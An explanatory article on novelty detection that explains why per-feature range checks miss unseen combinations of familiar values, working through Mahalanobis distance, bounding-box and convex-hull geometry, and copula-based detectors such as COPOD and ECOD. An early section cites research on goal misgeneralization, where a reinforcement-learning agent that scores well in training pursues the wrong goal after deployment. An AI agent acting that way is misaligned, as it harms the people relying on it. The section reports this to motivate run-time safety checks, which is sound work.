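# Marginal and Joint Novelty: Why Per-Feature Range Checks Miss Unseen Combinations

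## Marginal and joint novelty defined, with a two-feature example

Novelty detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the data a system learned from. Statisticians call such inputs outliers, machine-learning researchers call them anomalies or out-of-distribution inputs, and chemists speak of compounds outside a model's applicability domain. The simplest method in all of these fields is the range check, which accepts a new case if every measurement lies between the lowest and highest values of that measurement in the training data. The check needs almost no computation, and its rejections are easy to understand, but it ignores which values occur together. For example, if a car's training records include many motorway speeds and many three-metre gaps from traffic jams, but never both at once, the check will still accept a three-metre gap at motorway speed.

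A feature is one measured quantity, such as speed. A state is the full list of feature values at one moment. The marginal distribution of a feature describes how often each of its values occurs, regardless of the other features, while the joint distribution describes how often each combination of values occurs. The support of the training distribution is the region of feature space over which its probability is spread.

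Marginal distributions do not determine the joint distribution. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a set of tests for novelty detectors, takes the record of an agent's run and shuffles the values of some features across time. The features no longer line up with one another, much as if a software fault had mixed up which reading belongs to which sensor. But each feature keeps exactly the values it had, so a range check that passed the original record also passes the shuffled one.

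The states that pass a range check fill a bounding box. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012) describes this box as a hyper-rectangle (a rectangle in any number of dimensions) with sides parallel to the axes, bounded by each feature's minimum and maximum. QSAR models predict how a chemical behaves from its structure, and European rules on chemicals require their users to document where the predictions hold. According to the paper, the box cannot reveal empty regions in its interior and ignores correlation between features.

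### Why an agent should check before it acts

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that earn a high reward, which is a numerical score. A designer usually writes the reward by hand with certain situations in mind and tests it in those. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses rewards that are weighted sums of features. In its example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects grass and dirt, but the robot encounters lava. Its terrain classifier produces a meaningless label, and the reward computed from that label is arbitrary.

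They argue that a written reward is only evidence about what the designer wants, and that this evidence comes from the environments she considered. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour wherever there is no lava, so her tests, which had no lava, could not distinguish them. The same reasoning applies to combinations of features. If two sensors always agreed in training, the training data don't show which one the reward should follow when they disagree. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car whose designer wrote the reward for clear weather.

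In the example of speed and gap, suppose that training traffic almost always left more room at higher speed. A reward for speed alone and a reward for speed with enough room would then rank nearly all the training states the same way. They would rank states differently when the car is fast and the gap is small.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version. Its example is a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" works nearly as well as "go to the cheese". Let α be the share of training situations in which the two goals call for clearly different behaviour, and let ε be how far short of the best possible score training may stop. If α is no larger than ε, some policy counts as good enough in training and still pursues the wrong goal after deployment,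 though training won't necessarily find that policy. As a remedy, the paper has an adversary pick training situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, which brings the rare ones into training. This is not a novelty check, and it works only for situations the developers can generate. Other situations require a run-time check that detects when the agent is somewhere unfamiliar.

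The agent can then respond in different ways. Mittag and colleagues list deferring, intervening and reverting to a safe controller. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) builds the check into the control loop. The system measures how far the current observation is from familiar ones in a learned representation, and uses that distance to choose between the learned controller and a second one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses novelty scores to hold a language model's policy back from unfamiliar states, although researchers first devised these scores to send agents towards such states.

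### Two points and one formula

Our two features are speed and the gap to the car ahead. We standardise each by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so 2 means two standard deviations above average. We assume the two have correlation 0.9 and, for simplicity, a joint normal distribution. With about a thousand recorded moments, the extremes of each feature will fall a little beyond −3 and 3, so we set the range check's bounds at −3 and 3.

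At (2, 2) the car is fast and has a lot of room. At (2, −2) it is just as fast but almost touching the car in front. Both states pass the range checks. Narrower bounds would not help, because the ordinary states include (−2, −2), where slow traffic is packed close together. Any box that contains (2, 2) and (−2, −2) has a speed range that includes 2 and a gap range that includes −2, so it also contains (2, −2).

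The Mahalanobis distance, which the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936, separates them. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, give it in the standard form, here squared:

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the state, μ the mean of the training data and Σ the covariance matrix, the table of the variances of all features and the covariances of all pairs. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ shrinks distances along directions in which the data vary a lot and stretches them along directions in which the data hardly vary. For two standardised features with correlation ρ the formula reduces to

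D² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.9, the denominator is 0.19. For (2, 2), the numerator is 4 − 7.2 + 4 = 0.8, which gives D² ≈ 4.2. For (2, −2), the numerator is 4 + 7.2 + 4 = 15.2, which gives D² = 80. The straight-line distance from the mean is about 2.8 for both points.

The 80 is the sum of two parts. The speed alone contributes 2² = 4. Given a speed of 2, the expected gap is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, with a standard deviation of only √0.19 ≈ 0.44. A gap of −2 is 3.8 below the expected value, nearly nine of these standard deviations, and contributes the other 76. For (2, 2), the gap is only 0.2 above the expected value and contributes about 0.2.

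For two normal features, the chance of landing at distance D or further is exp(−D²/2). That is about 12 per cent for (2, 2) and about 4 in 10¹⁸ for (2, −2). The second figure shouldn't be taken literally, since real traffic does not follow a normal distribution that far out, but the ordering of the two points does not depend on its exact value. Rousseeuw and Hubert set the cutoff at the ellipse that holds 97.5 per cent of a normal distribution, which for two features means D² ≈ 7.4. The point (2, 2) is well inside that ellipse, and (2, −2) is far outside.

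Per-feature checks can also flag a point whose combination of values is not very unusual. In *The geometry of multivariate versus univariate outliers* (SAS, 2019), Rick Wicklin plots data simulated from a distribution that also has a correlation of 0.9, and adds two points by hand. One is extreme in both coordinates and has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.5, which 4.4 per cent of random draws would equal or exceed. The other has less extreme coordinates but a distance of 5, which about four draws in a million would equal or exceed. Wicklin was responding to a customer who had one case of each sort in his data and could not see how that was possible.

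The formula is only as reliable as its estimates of the mean and covariance. Rousseeuw and Hubert show this with the body and brain weights of 28 animal species, three of them dinosaurs with heavy bodies and small brains. The dinosaurs stretch the fitted ellipse toward themselves so much that they fall near its edge and look almost normal. When the mean and covariance are estimated from the most tightly clustered part of the data, all three show up as outliers. A few faulty stretches in an agent's training log could hide later faults in the same way.

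### The definitions made exact

A state has marginal novelty if at least one feature takes a value outside what the training data contain for that feature. It has joint novelty if each feature value is familiar but their combination lies far from all training data. In the example, (4, 4) has marginal novelty and (2, −2) has joint novelty.

A state with three or more features can have both marginal and joint novelty, because joint novelty can apply to only some of the features. Suppose we add road temperature to speed and gap. A car that is fast and close on a road hotter than any recorded before has marginal novelty in temperature and joint novelty in speed and gap. A range check would flag this car because of the temperature, but it would not flag the same car on a mild day.

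The closest published match to these two terms is in *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023). It calls test data "out-of-support" when some of it falls where the training distribution has zero probability. "Out-of-combination" is a special case in which each part of the input stays within its own training support, but the pair may fall outside the joint support. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) has a similar notion, compositional support. In its demonstration with small drawn figures, a model fitted the training combinations almost perfectly but failed on a test set that contained all combinations of the same components.

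These definitions depend on support, while the ones used here depend on distance. A normal distribution has positive density everywhere, so the point (2, −2) in the running example is inside the support. Calling it novel requires choosing a distance measure and a cutoff. Mahalanobis distance suits a single, roughly elliptical cloud of data. If the training states lay on a ring, the empty centre would be exactly at the mean and score zero. Nearest-neighbour distance and statistical depth are other ways to measure remoteness, and copulas separate the dependence between features from each feature's own distribution.

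A range check can also miss marginal novelty. If a car's records contain only town speeds and motorway speeds, a speed halfway between them falls within the range even though it was never recorded.

Novelty of either kind does not mean that the system will fail. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, study an extreme form of joint novelty in which every training example has just one active feature, as when a laboratory has tested each drug alone and wants to predict the effect of a mixture. They prove that for one family of models, the single-drug data determine the predictions for every combination of doses that were each tested alone. The proof requires random variation to enter the model before the nonlinear step, and the result does not hold for classical models that add it at the end. Netanyahu and colleagues also need a special structure,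 and warn that without further assumptions unseen combinations may be as hard as any other extrapolation. A novelty check therefore shows that the training data no longer give grounds to trust the system's output, but the output may still be correct.

### When a range check is enough

The squared distances of the two points in the example are 8/(1 + ρ) and 8/(1 − ρ). As the correlation ρ rises from 0 toward 1, the first falls from 8 toward 4 and the second grows without bound.

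| Correlation ρ | D² of (2, 2) | D² of (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 4.2 | 80 |
| 0.99 | 4.0 | 800 |

When the correlation is zero, the formula adds up the squared standardised values, so a score computed feature by feature loses no information. More generally, if features are independent, every combination of their possible values is possible, and a range check has no dependence to miss. The features must also be well sampled, or the bounds will be wrong. Even then, the training data will lack many combinations. For example, if speed and gap are independent, a speed above 2 together with a gap below −2 occurs about once in 1,900 moments. A log of a thousand moments may well contain none, but such a case would not break any pattern between the features.

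Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. The ring has zero correlation and a hole in the middle.

When features are correlated, one simple fix is to rotate the axes to follow the data before taking minima and maxima. Sahigara and colleagues describe this as a bounding box on principal components. In the example, the new axes would be "speed and gap together" and "speed minus gap", and (2, −2) would lie almost nine standard deviations out on the second. The rotated box still contains empty regions. Another option is to keep the plain box and add a joint measure. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS*, a study of how a family of persistent industrial chemicals acts on a receptor protein, does this with leverage, a measure of distance from the centre of the training data that rises with Mahalanobis distance.

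### Kinds of evidence

ROC-AUC, the usual measure for comparing detectors, is the probability that a detector scores a random anomaly above a random normal point. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. It doesn't require an alarm threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare, but it also doesn't show how many false alarms a detector would raise at the threshold used in practice.

Mathematics can only partly answer how much a range check misses in practice. Under stated assumptions, researchers can prove how much of the box formed by the feature ranges must be empty, or how many examples a joint estimate needs, but not how often real states fall in the empty part. They can measure that frequency in a simulation, but only for a world whose rules they wrote. Simulations also let them insert an anomaly that is unusual only in its combination of features. Public benchmarks use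 real data, but their results depend on which anomalies they contain. If most of the anomalies are extreme in at least one feature, a per-feature score will look as good as a joint one.

Experiments on neural networks and agents test whether a detector flags a new combination and whether behaviour suffers, but only in the few environments researchers have built. Records from factories, hospitals and ecosystems show that such combinations occur without anyone deliberately creating them, though usually with no controlled comparison. Driving and aviation standards show what engineers must document before a system may operate, and whether they must document it one condition at a time.

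## Geometric proofs that most of a per-feature box is empty

A rounded cloud of data does not reach the corners of its bounding box, where many features are extreme at once. With two features these corners are a small part of the box, but with ten or twenty they make up nearly all of it.

### A ball inside a cube

Suppose the training states evenly fill a ball of radius 1. Each feature then runs from −1 to 1, so the bounding box is a cube with sides of length 2. With d features the cube has volume 2ᵈ. The ball has volume π^(d/2) / Γ(1 + d/2), the standard formula that Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, use. The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions, and for even d the term Γ(1 + d/2) is simply (d/2)!. Dividing the ball's volume by the cube's gives

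share of the cube = (π/4)^(d/2) / (d/2)!

For two features, this fraction is π/4, or about 0.785. For ten, it is 0.299 / 120, or about 0.0025. For twenty, the factorial in the denominator is about 3.6 million.

The share falls because a state is in the ball only if the squares of its features add up to 1 or less. For a random point in the cube, each square averages 1/3. With ten features, the sum averages about 3.3, so a sum of 1 or less is rare.

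The features of a state in the ball are uncorrelated but not independent, because if one is at its limit of 1, all the others must be 0. Independent, evenly spread features would fill the whole cube, so the calculation applies only to data whose features constrain one another.

### Adding correlation

Correlation flattens the ball into an ellipsoid. Let R be the correlation matrix, which is the covariance matrix of standardised features, and take the states with xᵀR⁻¹x ≤ 1. The largest value that any single feature reaches on this ellipsoid is still 1, whatever the correlations are. The ellipsoid therefore touches every face of the same cube, and a range check cannot distinguish it from the ball. Its volume is the ball's volume times √det R, where the determinant det R is 1 for uncorrelated features and falls towards 0 as they become more strongly related. If every pair of features has the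 same correlation ρ,

det R = (1 − ρ)^(d−1) × (1 + (d − 1)ρ)

For two features, the determinant of the correlation matrix is 1 − ρ², or 0.19 in the example of speed and gap. For ten features with every pairwise correlation equal to 0.9, it is 0.1⁹ × 9.1, whose square root is about 0.000095. Multiplying this by 0.0025, the share of its bounding cube that a ten-dimensional ball fills, gives 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so the ellipsoid fills about one four-millionth of its box.

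| Features | Ball's share of the box | Ellipsoid's share, all correlations 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.785 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.164 | 0.0035 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 20 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

These figures somewhat overstate how empty the box is for normally distributed data, which have no sharp edge. With ten features and bounds at −3 and 3, the ellipsoid that touches the faces of the box contains only about 47 per cent of ordinary states. An ellipsoid that contains 97.5 per cent of them extends beyond the faces, but with correlations of 0.9 its volume is still only about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ of the box's, so the box is almost entirely empty.

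### Combinations ruled out and combinations not yet seen

Part of a box can also be empty because the training data are finite. If we divide each of ten features into ten bins, the box has ten billion (10¹⁰) cells. A log of a million states can occupy at most one cell in 10,000. Visiting every cell once would take about 32 years at ten readings a second, even if no reading repeated a cell.

If the ten features were independent and evenly distributed, every combination would be equally likely, yet about 9,999 of every 10,000 new states would still land in a cell with no training example. A detector that flagged every state in an empty cell as novel would be useless, because it would flag nearly all ordinary states.

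Researchers who build artificial populations for traffic simulations have names for both kinds of empty cell. *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis* (2019) calls a combination a structural zero if it is impossible, and a sampling zero if it exists in the population but is missing from the survey. A seven-year-old with a driving licence would be a structural zero, while a 72-year-old farmer who commutes by taxi from a seven-person household might well be a sampling zero.

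*Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models* (Tang, Lu and Feng, 2025) counts the combinations of attributes found in South Korean travel surveys of 1,066,319 people. The surveys recorded 13 attributes, including age group, income and means of commuting. About 197 million combinations were possible, but only 264,005, or roughly one in 750, appeared among the respondents.

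The researchers then drew a random 5 per cent sample, which contained 30,820 combinations. These combinations covered 56 per cent of the people in the surveys, including the sampled people themselves. Among the people not sampled, about 46 per cent had a combination that nobody in the sample had. A check of each attribute separately would almost certainly have passed them all, since even the rarest category, the seven-person household, accounts for 0.14 per cent of respondents and would appear dozens of times in the sample.

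A good joint detector has to accept most sampling zeros and reject structural ones, although neither kind appears in the training data. It can do this only by assuming something about the shape of the distribution, for example that it is smooth or elliptical, and estimating that shape also takes data. Tang and colleagues trained a generative model on the 5 per cent sample and used it to generate as many artificial people as there were respondents. The generated combinations covered 84 per cent of the respondents, up from 56 per cent, but 19 per cent of the artificial people had combinations that no respondent had. The researchers count these as structural zeros, which probably overstates the number, because the surveys are themselves a sample of the country. *Feasible and Novel Synthetic Population Generation with Tabular and Sequential Travel Attributes* (2026) also criticises coverage figures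 in this field for mixing combinations already seen in training with valid new ones.

### False alarms from the box itself

Although a range check accepts far too many combinations, it also rejects ordinary states, and does so more often as features are added. Take 1,000 training examples and one new state from the same source. For any one feature, the new value is equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,001 values. It is therefore the largest with probability 1/1,001 and the smallest with the same probability. With 100 independent features, the probability that at least one value breaks an observed minimum or maximum is

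1 − (1 − 2/1,001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

This holds for any continuous distribution. With 100 features, about 18 per cent of ordinary new states would set off the alarm, compared with 2 per cent for ten features and 86 per cent for a thousand. Reducing the 100-feature rate to 1 per cent would take about 20,000 examples. Correlation lowers these rates, since related features tend to go outside their previous ranges together. Engineers can also widen the bounds, but that adds more empty space to the box.

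### Volume is not probability

The empty part of the box, however large, has almost no probability under the training distribution, so an agent will almost never enter it if deployment exactly matches training.

In the speed and gap example, the ellipse that touches the bounds at −3 and 3 covers 34 per cent of the box and contains about 99 per cent of ordinary states. The other 66 per cent of the box contains fewer than one ordinary state in a hundred. If the features became independent while each kept its own distribution, as happens when Mittag and colleagues shuffle an agent's record, about 35 per cent of states would fall inside the box but outside the ellipse. The range check would still raise an alarm for only about 0.5 per cent of all states.

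It also matters why a combination was missing. A region left empty by a physical law is safer to ignore than one left empty by the habits of whoever produced the training data. In the example, a fast car close behind another was physically possible but rare because drivers kept their distance, and a learned controller might not.

An agent can also reach empty regions by searching for high scores. A model's errors are often largest far from its training data, and some make a bad option look excellent, so an optimiser looking for the best predicted outcome will tend to select those options. Zhu and Burer (2025), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, measured this effect by comparing searches limited to the bounding box with searches limited to the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the training points. With two features, the hull has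 the outline of a rubber band stretched around the points.

In one of their tests, the training points lay around the origin at distances between 0.5 and 1.5, so the corners of the search space were empty. A solver then searched for the best solution using a neural network trained on those points. Restricting the search to the hull instead of the box lowered the median prediction error at the chosen solution by 10 per cent with five features and by 81 per cent with ten. On a different problem with 20 features, the reduction was 91 per cent. One would expect this pattern if the solver was exploiting the corners, although the problems are artificial and the 20-feature one isn't directly comparable with the others.

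The box did less harm in several other tests. On one standard two-feature function, the box and the hull gave the same median error. In a case study that set avocado prices in eight US regions, replacing the box with the hull lowered the predicted profit for one week only slightly, from $39.5 million to $38.0 million. The true profit at those prices is unknown, so we can't tell which limit gave the better prediction.

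### The convex hull as a repair

The hull seems a natural replacement for the box because it assumes nothing about the distribution and its shape follows correlations between features. In the running example, a hull around a thousand training points would exclude the fast, close state (2, −2).

Testing a new state does not require drawing the hull, which is impractical with many features. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, describe a simpler test. A state z lies inside the hull of the training points x₁ to xₙ if there are weights y₁ to yₙ, none of them negative, such that

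z = y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ and y₁ + … + yₙ = 1

In other words, z must be a weighted average of training states. A linear-programming solver can determine efficiently whether such weights exist.

With many features, however, almost no new state passes a hull check. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, tested this on the standard image collections MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet. They used a trained neural network to turn each image into 512 features, picked some of these features at random, and checked how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 10 features, 90 to 95 per cent did, compared with 21 to 52 per cent with 20 features and 0 to 14 per cent with 30. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so with 30 features a hull-based novelty check would have raised false alarms for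 most of them.

The paper also states a theorem for points spread evenly in a ball. Under this theorem, as the number of features d grows, a new point almost surely falls inside the hull if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d training points, and almost surely outside if there are fewer. That threshold is far too low. It comes from an older result about a different event, that every training point is a corner of the hull. Bonnet and colleagues give the correct growth rate for a new point, roughly d^(d/2). For 100 features, the paper's threshold is about 10¹³ points, whereas their formula requires about 10⁹³ for an even chance of landing inside. The mistake makes the paper's conclusion look weaker than it is.

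Other shapes need fewer points, but the number still grows exponentially. *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube* (Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid) proved that for points spread evenly in a cube, the number needed grows like a constant raised to the power d. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) gives the constant as about 2.14, which means about 10³³ points for 100 features. A box describes this data correctly, because the features are independent. With 1,000 examples of 100 such features, the range check wrongly rejects 18 per cent of new states, while the hull wrongly rejects practically all of them.

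In *Threshold for the expected measure of the convex hull of random points*, Pafis (2023) proves a general theorem that gives a threshold of e^(d/2) points for d independent normal features. The same threshold applies to correlated normal features, as long as none is an exact linear combination of the others, because stretching or slanting the data moves the hull and the new points together. The threshold is about 22,000 points for 20 features and 3.3 million for 30. Balestriero and colleagues used 50,000 training images each from MNIST and CIFAR and a million from ImageNet, so the theorem predicts the drop roughly where they found it, although the theorem strictly applies only in the limit of many features.

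Data with a simple underlying structure can have the same problem. Balestriero and colleagues sampled points along a single curve that bends through d dimensions. One number fixes a point's position on the curve, yet the number of points needed still grew exponentially with d. Adding dimensions made no difference only when the data lay in a flat four-dimensional subspace. If there are more features than training examples, the hull has no volume, and Barbiero and colleagues call computing it "ultimately useless".

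The two groups disagree about what it means for an input to lie outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull says little about performance, because image models work well even though nearly all their inputs lie outside it. Barbiero and colleagues studied 109 data sets, some with as few as two features, and consider the hull a useful guide. Each view is plausible for the data that group examined. With a handful of features, states rarely fall outside the hull, so one that does may be worth an alarm, but with a hundred features almost every state falls outside.

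### Holes inside the hull

A hull can also accept states that it should reject. For example, the empty centre of a ring of training states passes the weighted-average test because it is the average of any two opposite points. A hull around two separate clusters likewise includes the empty space between them. More data from the same ring or clusters would not help, because the hull would still include the empty region.

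Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, tested how much this matters on eight artificial data sets with two features each. They trained a neural network on each set and used a solver to find the network's lowest prediction. They compared searches confined to the hull with searches confined to a boundary that a one-class support vector machine had learned from the training points. Such a boundary can follow dents in the data and leave out holes.

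On a banana-shaped set, the network's prediction error at the chosen point was 8.52 with the hull and 0.11 with the flexible boundary. The errors were 3.65 and 0.01 for two separate circles, and 0.41 and 0.02 for a circle with a hole. The two methods did about equally well on three of the eight sets, so a hull that fits the data poorly does not always lead to a bad result.

Holes also occur in industrial data. Schweidtmann and colleagues examined about 10,000 records from a unit that recovers sulphur from waste gas at a plant in Priolo, Italy. The model of the unit had 20 inputs, too many to plot, so they used persistent homology, a method that connects points at gradually increasing distances and records which gaps stay open longest. They found several lasting holes and a separate cluster, so they chose a flexible boundary over the convex hull.

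## Copula theory and the detectors named after it

A box or a hull only classifies a state as inside or outside, while a probability density gives each state a graded score. A theorem from 1959 splits that score into one part for each feature and one part for their combination.

### Sklar's theorem

The first step is to replace each value with its rank, the probability of a value at or below it. If F₁ is the cumulative distribution function of speed, a speed of x₁ has rank u₁ = F₁(x₁). In the running example, a speed of 2 has rank 0.977 and a gap of −2 has rank 0.023. The ranks of any continuous feature are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever its distribution, so the joint distribution of several features' ranks describes only how the features depend on each other. Statisticians call this joint distribution a copula.

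The mathematician Abe Sklar proved that a copula C connects every joint distribution F to its marginals:

F(x₁, …, x_d) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d))

For continuous features there is exactly one such copula. For a feature that takes only a few values, such as the gear a car is in, several copulas fit equally well. Pearson, Zanello and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Anomaly Detection via Differentiable D-vine Copulas*, build a detector on the density form of the theorem, which follows by differentiation:

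f(x₁, …, x_d) = f₁(x₁) × … × f_d(x_d) × c(u₁, …, u_d)

The copula density c compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if the features were independent. A value of 1 means no difference. Taking logarithms and changing the sign turns the product into a sum:

−log f = −log f₁(x₁) − … − log f_d(x_d) − log c(u₁, …, u_d)

The left side is a novelty score, since it is large where the density is low. On the right are one term for each feature and a single dependence term. For two standardised normal features with correlation ρ, the copula density is

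log c = −½ log(1 − ρ²) − (ρ²(x₁² + x₂²) − 2ρx₁x₂) / (2(1 − ρ²))

With ρ = 0.9, and adding the point (4, 4) from the definition of marginal novelty, the terms are:

| State | Two marginal terms | Dependence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 5.8 | −2.7 | 3.1 |
| (2, −2) | 5.8 | 35.2 | 41.0 |
| (4, 4) | 17.8 | −8.4 | 9.4 |

The marginal terms of (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equal because the normal density is the same at 2 and −2. The whole difference of 37.9 therefore comes from the dependence term. The 37.9 is half the difference between the points' squared Mahalanobis distances, 80 and 4.2.

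The dependence term of (4, 4) is strongly negative because one would expect a record gap at a record speed. A detector that used only this term would rate (4, 4) as more ordinary than (2, 2), so it would also need a range check.

### COPOD

The best-known detector with "copula" in its name leaves the dependence term out. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *COPOD*, short for copula-based outlier detection, score a state in four steps:

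1. For each feature, find the share of training values at or below the state's value (the left tail) and the share at or above it (the right tail).
2. Add up the negative logarithms of the left-tail shares, and do the same for the right-tail shares.
3. Form a third sum that takes the left tail for features whose training data skew to the left and the right tail for all others.
4. Use the largest of the three sums as the score.

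None of these steps looks at two features together. The derivation does begin with a joint quantity, the share of training points that are no larger than the new state in every feature at once. This share is the empirical copula, and it shrinks quickly as features are added. With ten independent features, only about one training point in a thousand lies below the median in all of them. At this point in the derivation, Li and colleagues replace the joint share by a product of separate ones:

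share of points with U₁ ≤ u₁, …, U_d ≤ u_d ≈ u₁ × … × u_d

They then take logarithms so that the product does not vanish. The joint share also has a logarithm when it isn't zero, but only the product's logarithm splits into a sum over features. The product equals the joint share when the features are independent, and *CoCAI* (2025), which describes a copula-based detector for time series, defines the independence copula as this same product. So COPOD does use a copula, but one that assumes, before it has any data, that the features are independent. Shuffling each feature of the training record separately, as Mittag and colleagues do with an agent's run, would leave the fitted COPOD detector unchanged.

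For a normal feature, a value of 2 has a right-tail share of 0.023 and a left-tail share of 0.977, whose negative logarithms are 3.78 and 0.02. For −2, the two are swapped. The common state (2, 2) therefore has a right-tail sum of about 7.6. The unseen combination (2, −2) has a sum of about 3.8 in each tail, because each sum adds one large term and one tiny one.

COPOD thus gives the fast car with a lot of room twice the anomaly score of the fast car that is almost touching the one in front. An alarm set low enough to catch the second car, (2, −2), which scores 3.8, would also go off for about 29 per cent of ordinary states.

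If the training speeds skew slightly right and the gaps slightly left by chance, the third sum combines the two rare tails of (2, −2) and also reaches 7.6, so the two states tie. With correlation 0.9 and no true skew, this happens in about one training sample in eight.

Even with the true joint probability restored, COPOD would score the strange state (2, −2) below (2, 2). The chance that speed and gap are both at least 2 is about 0.013, which gives (2, 2) a score of 4.3. The chance that speed is at most 2 and gap is at most −2 is still 0.023, so (2, −2) stays at 3.8. The state is strange because the probability of a speed of at least 2 with a gap of at most −2 is below 10⁻²⁰. COPOD never computes that probability, because its left and right sums cover only two of the 2ᵈ corners for d features, the one where all features are low and the one where all are high.

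### ECOD

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022) drop "copula" from the name of their detector, *ECOD*, and explicitly assume independent features. They compute the same three sums and take the largest, so the scores of 7.6 and 3.8 apply here too. They also mention the 2ᵈ corners, but consider checking them all impractical when d is large.

One reason to use such a score is that its running time grows only linearly with the number of records and features. A laptop handled a million records with 10,000 features in about an hour and a half. A user can also see which feature contributed most to a record's score. Both papers report that their own detector had the best average result of those they compared on 30 public data sets.

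The 2022 paper explains this success by arguing that an outlier is unlikely to resemble normal points in every dimension. Whether this is true depends on which anomalies occur, so it will hold in some applications but not others. In their conclusion, Li and colleagues leave relations between features to future work. They suggest using vine copulas or graphical models to find blocks of strongly correlated features, and estimating a joint distribution only within each block. They expect this to require some tuning, which ECOD avoids.

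COPOD's name can easily mislead users into thinking it models dependence between features. *EngineAD* (2026), a collection of vehicle engine data for testing detectors, describes COPOD as using copulas "to model feature dependencies robustly". It contrasts this with HBOS, a score built from one histogram per feature, which it describes as assuming independence. Both detectors score each feature separately, so these descriptions could mislead an engineer choosing between them.

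### Estimating the dependence term

The simplest detector that does estimate dependence uses a Gaussian copula. It converts each rank u into the value z that has this rank in a standard normal distribution, and computes the correlation matrix R of these values. The log copula density is then

log c = −½ log det R − ½ zᵀ(R⁻¹ − I)z

where I is the identity matrix. The term zᵀR⁻¹z is a squared Mahalanobis distance, and subtracting zᵀz removes the part that each feature contributes alone. Unlike the plain Mahalanobis distance, this works for features with lopsided distributions, such as a gap that can't fall below zero but can be very long.

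The Gaussian copula assumes no tail dependence, as *CoCAI* points out. Under this copula, as one feature becomes more extreme, the chance that the other is equally extreme falls to zero. The Student t copula keeps that chance above zero, and the chance is higher when the copula's extra parameter, the degrees of freedom, is lower.

The choice of copula has a large effect on the running example. With a correlation parameter of 0.9, the dependence terms of (2, 2) and (2, −2) differ by 37.9 under the Gaussian copula and by 7.8 under a t copula with four degrees of freedom. The second combination is therefore about 3 × 10¹⁶ times less likely than the first under the Gaussian copula, but only about 2,400 times less likely under the t copula. Both copulas rank the states correctly, but an engineer who wants to set an alarm at a stated probability needs to know which one fits the tails, where there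 are few data.

With many features, one formula for all the dependence is usually too rigid. *Copula-based anomaly scoring and localization for large-scale, high-dimensional continuous data* (Horváth, Kovács and colleagues, 2019) models only selected pairs. The method measures how much information each feature gives about every other feature, then connects all the features in a tree that keeps the most informative links. A tree over d features has d − 1 links, and each link gets its own copula. To score a pair of values, the method draws samples from the fitted distribution of that pair and computes the share with a higher density. A score of 0.99 means that 99 per cent of the samples are more typical than the observed pair.

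Horváth and colleagues applied this to 1.5 million hourly records from a Western European mobile network, each with 54 performance counters. The tree used 53 of the 1,431 possible pairs. A flexible non-parametric copula fitted best for 25 pairs and the t copula for 15, while the Gaussian copula fitted best for none. This is weak evidence against the Gaussian copula, because they chose by likelihood alone. The Gaussian copula is a limiting case of the t copula, so it could hardly have scored higher on that criterion.

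A tree leaves out any direct relation between features it does not link. Suppose the features are speed, gap and brake pressure, and the tree links speed to gap and gap to brake pressure. Under this model, speed adds no information about brake pressure once the gap is known. In real traffic, a faster car at the same gap would probably brake harder.

### Vine copulas

A vine copula adds the missing relations by stacking further trees on the first. For three features the density is

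f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(x₁) f₂(x₂) f₃(x₃) × c₁₂(u₁, u₂) × c₂₃(u₂, u₃) × c₁₃|₂(u₁|₂, u₃|₂)

If the features are speed, gap and brake pressure in that order, the two links of the tree are c₁₂, for speed and gap, and c₂₃, for gap and brake pressure. The last factor, c₁₃|₂, describes how speed and brake pressure vary together at a given gap. Its inputs are conditional ranks. For example, u₁|₂ is the rank of the car's speed among states with the same gap, calculated from a partial derivative of the copula already fitted to speed and gap. A fast car with little brake pressure could look normal in both links and still have a very low c₁₃|₂.

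A full vine on d features needs one copula for every pair, or d(d − 1)/2 in total. That is 3 for three features, 45 for ten and 1,431 for the 54 counters of the mobile network. The trees also have to be fitted in order, because each takes its inputs from the one below, so an early mistake affects every tree above it.

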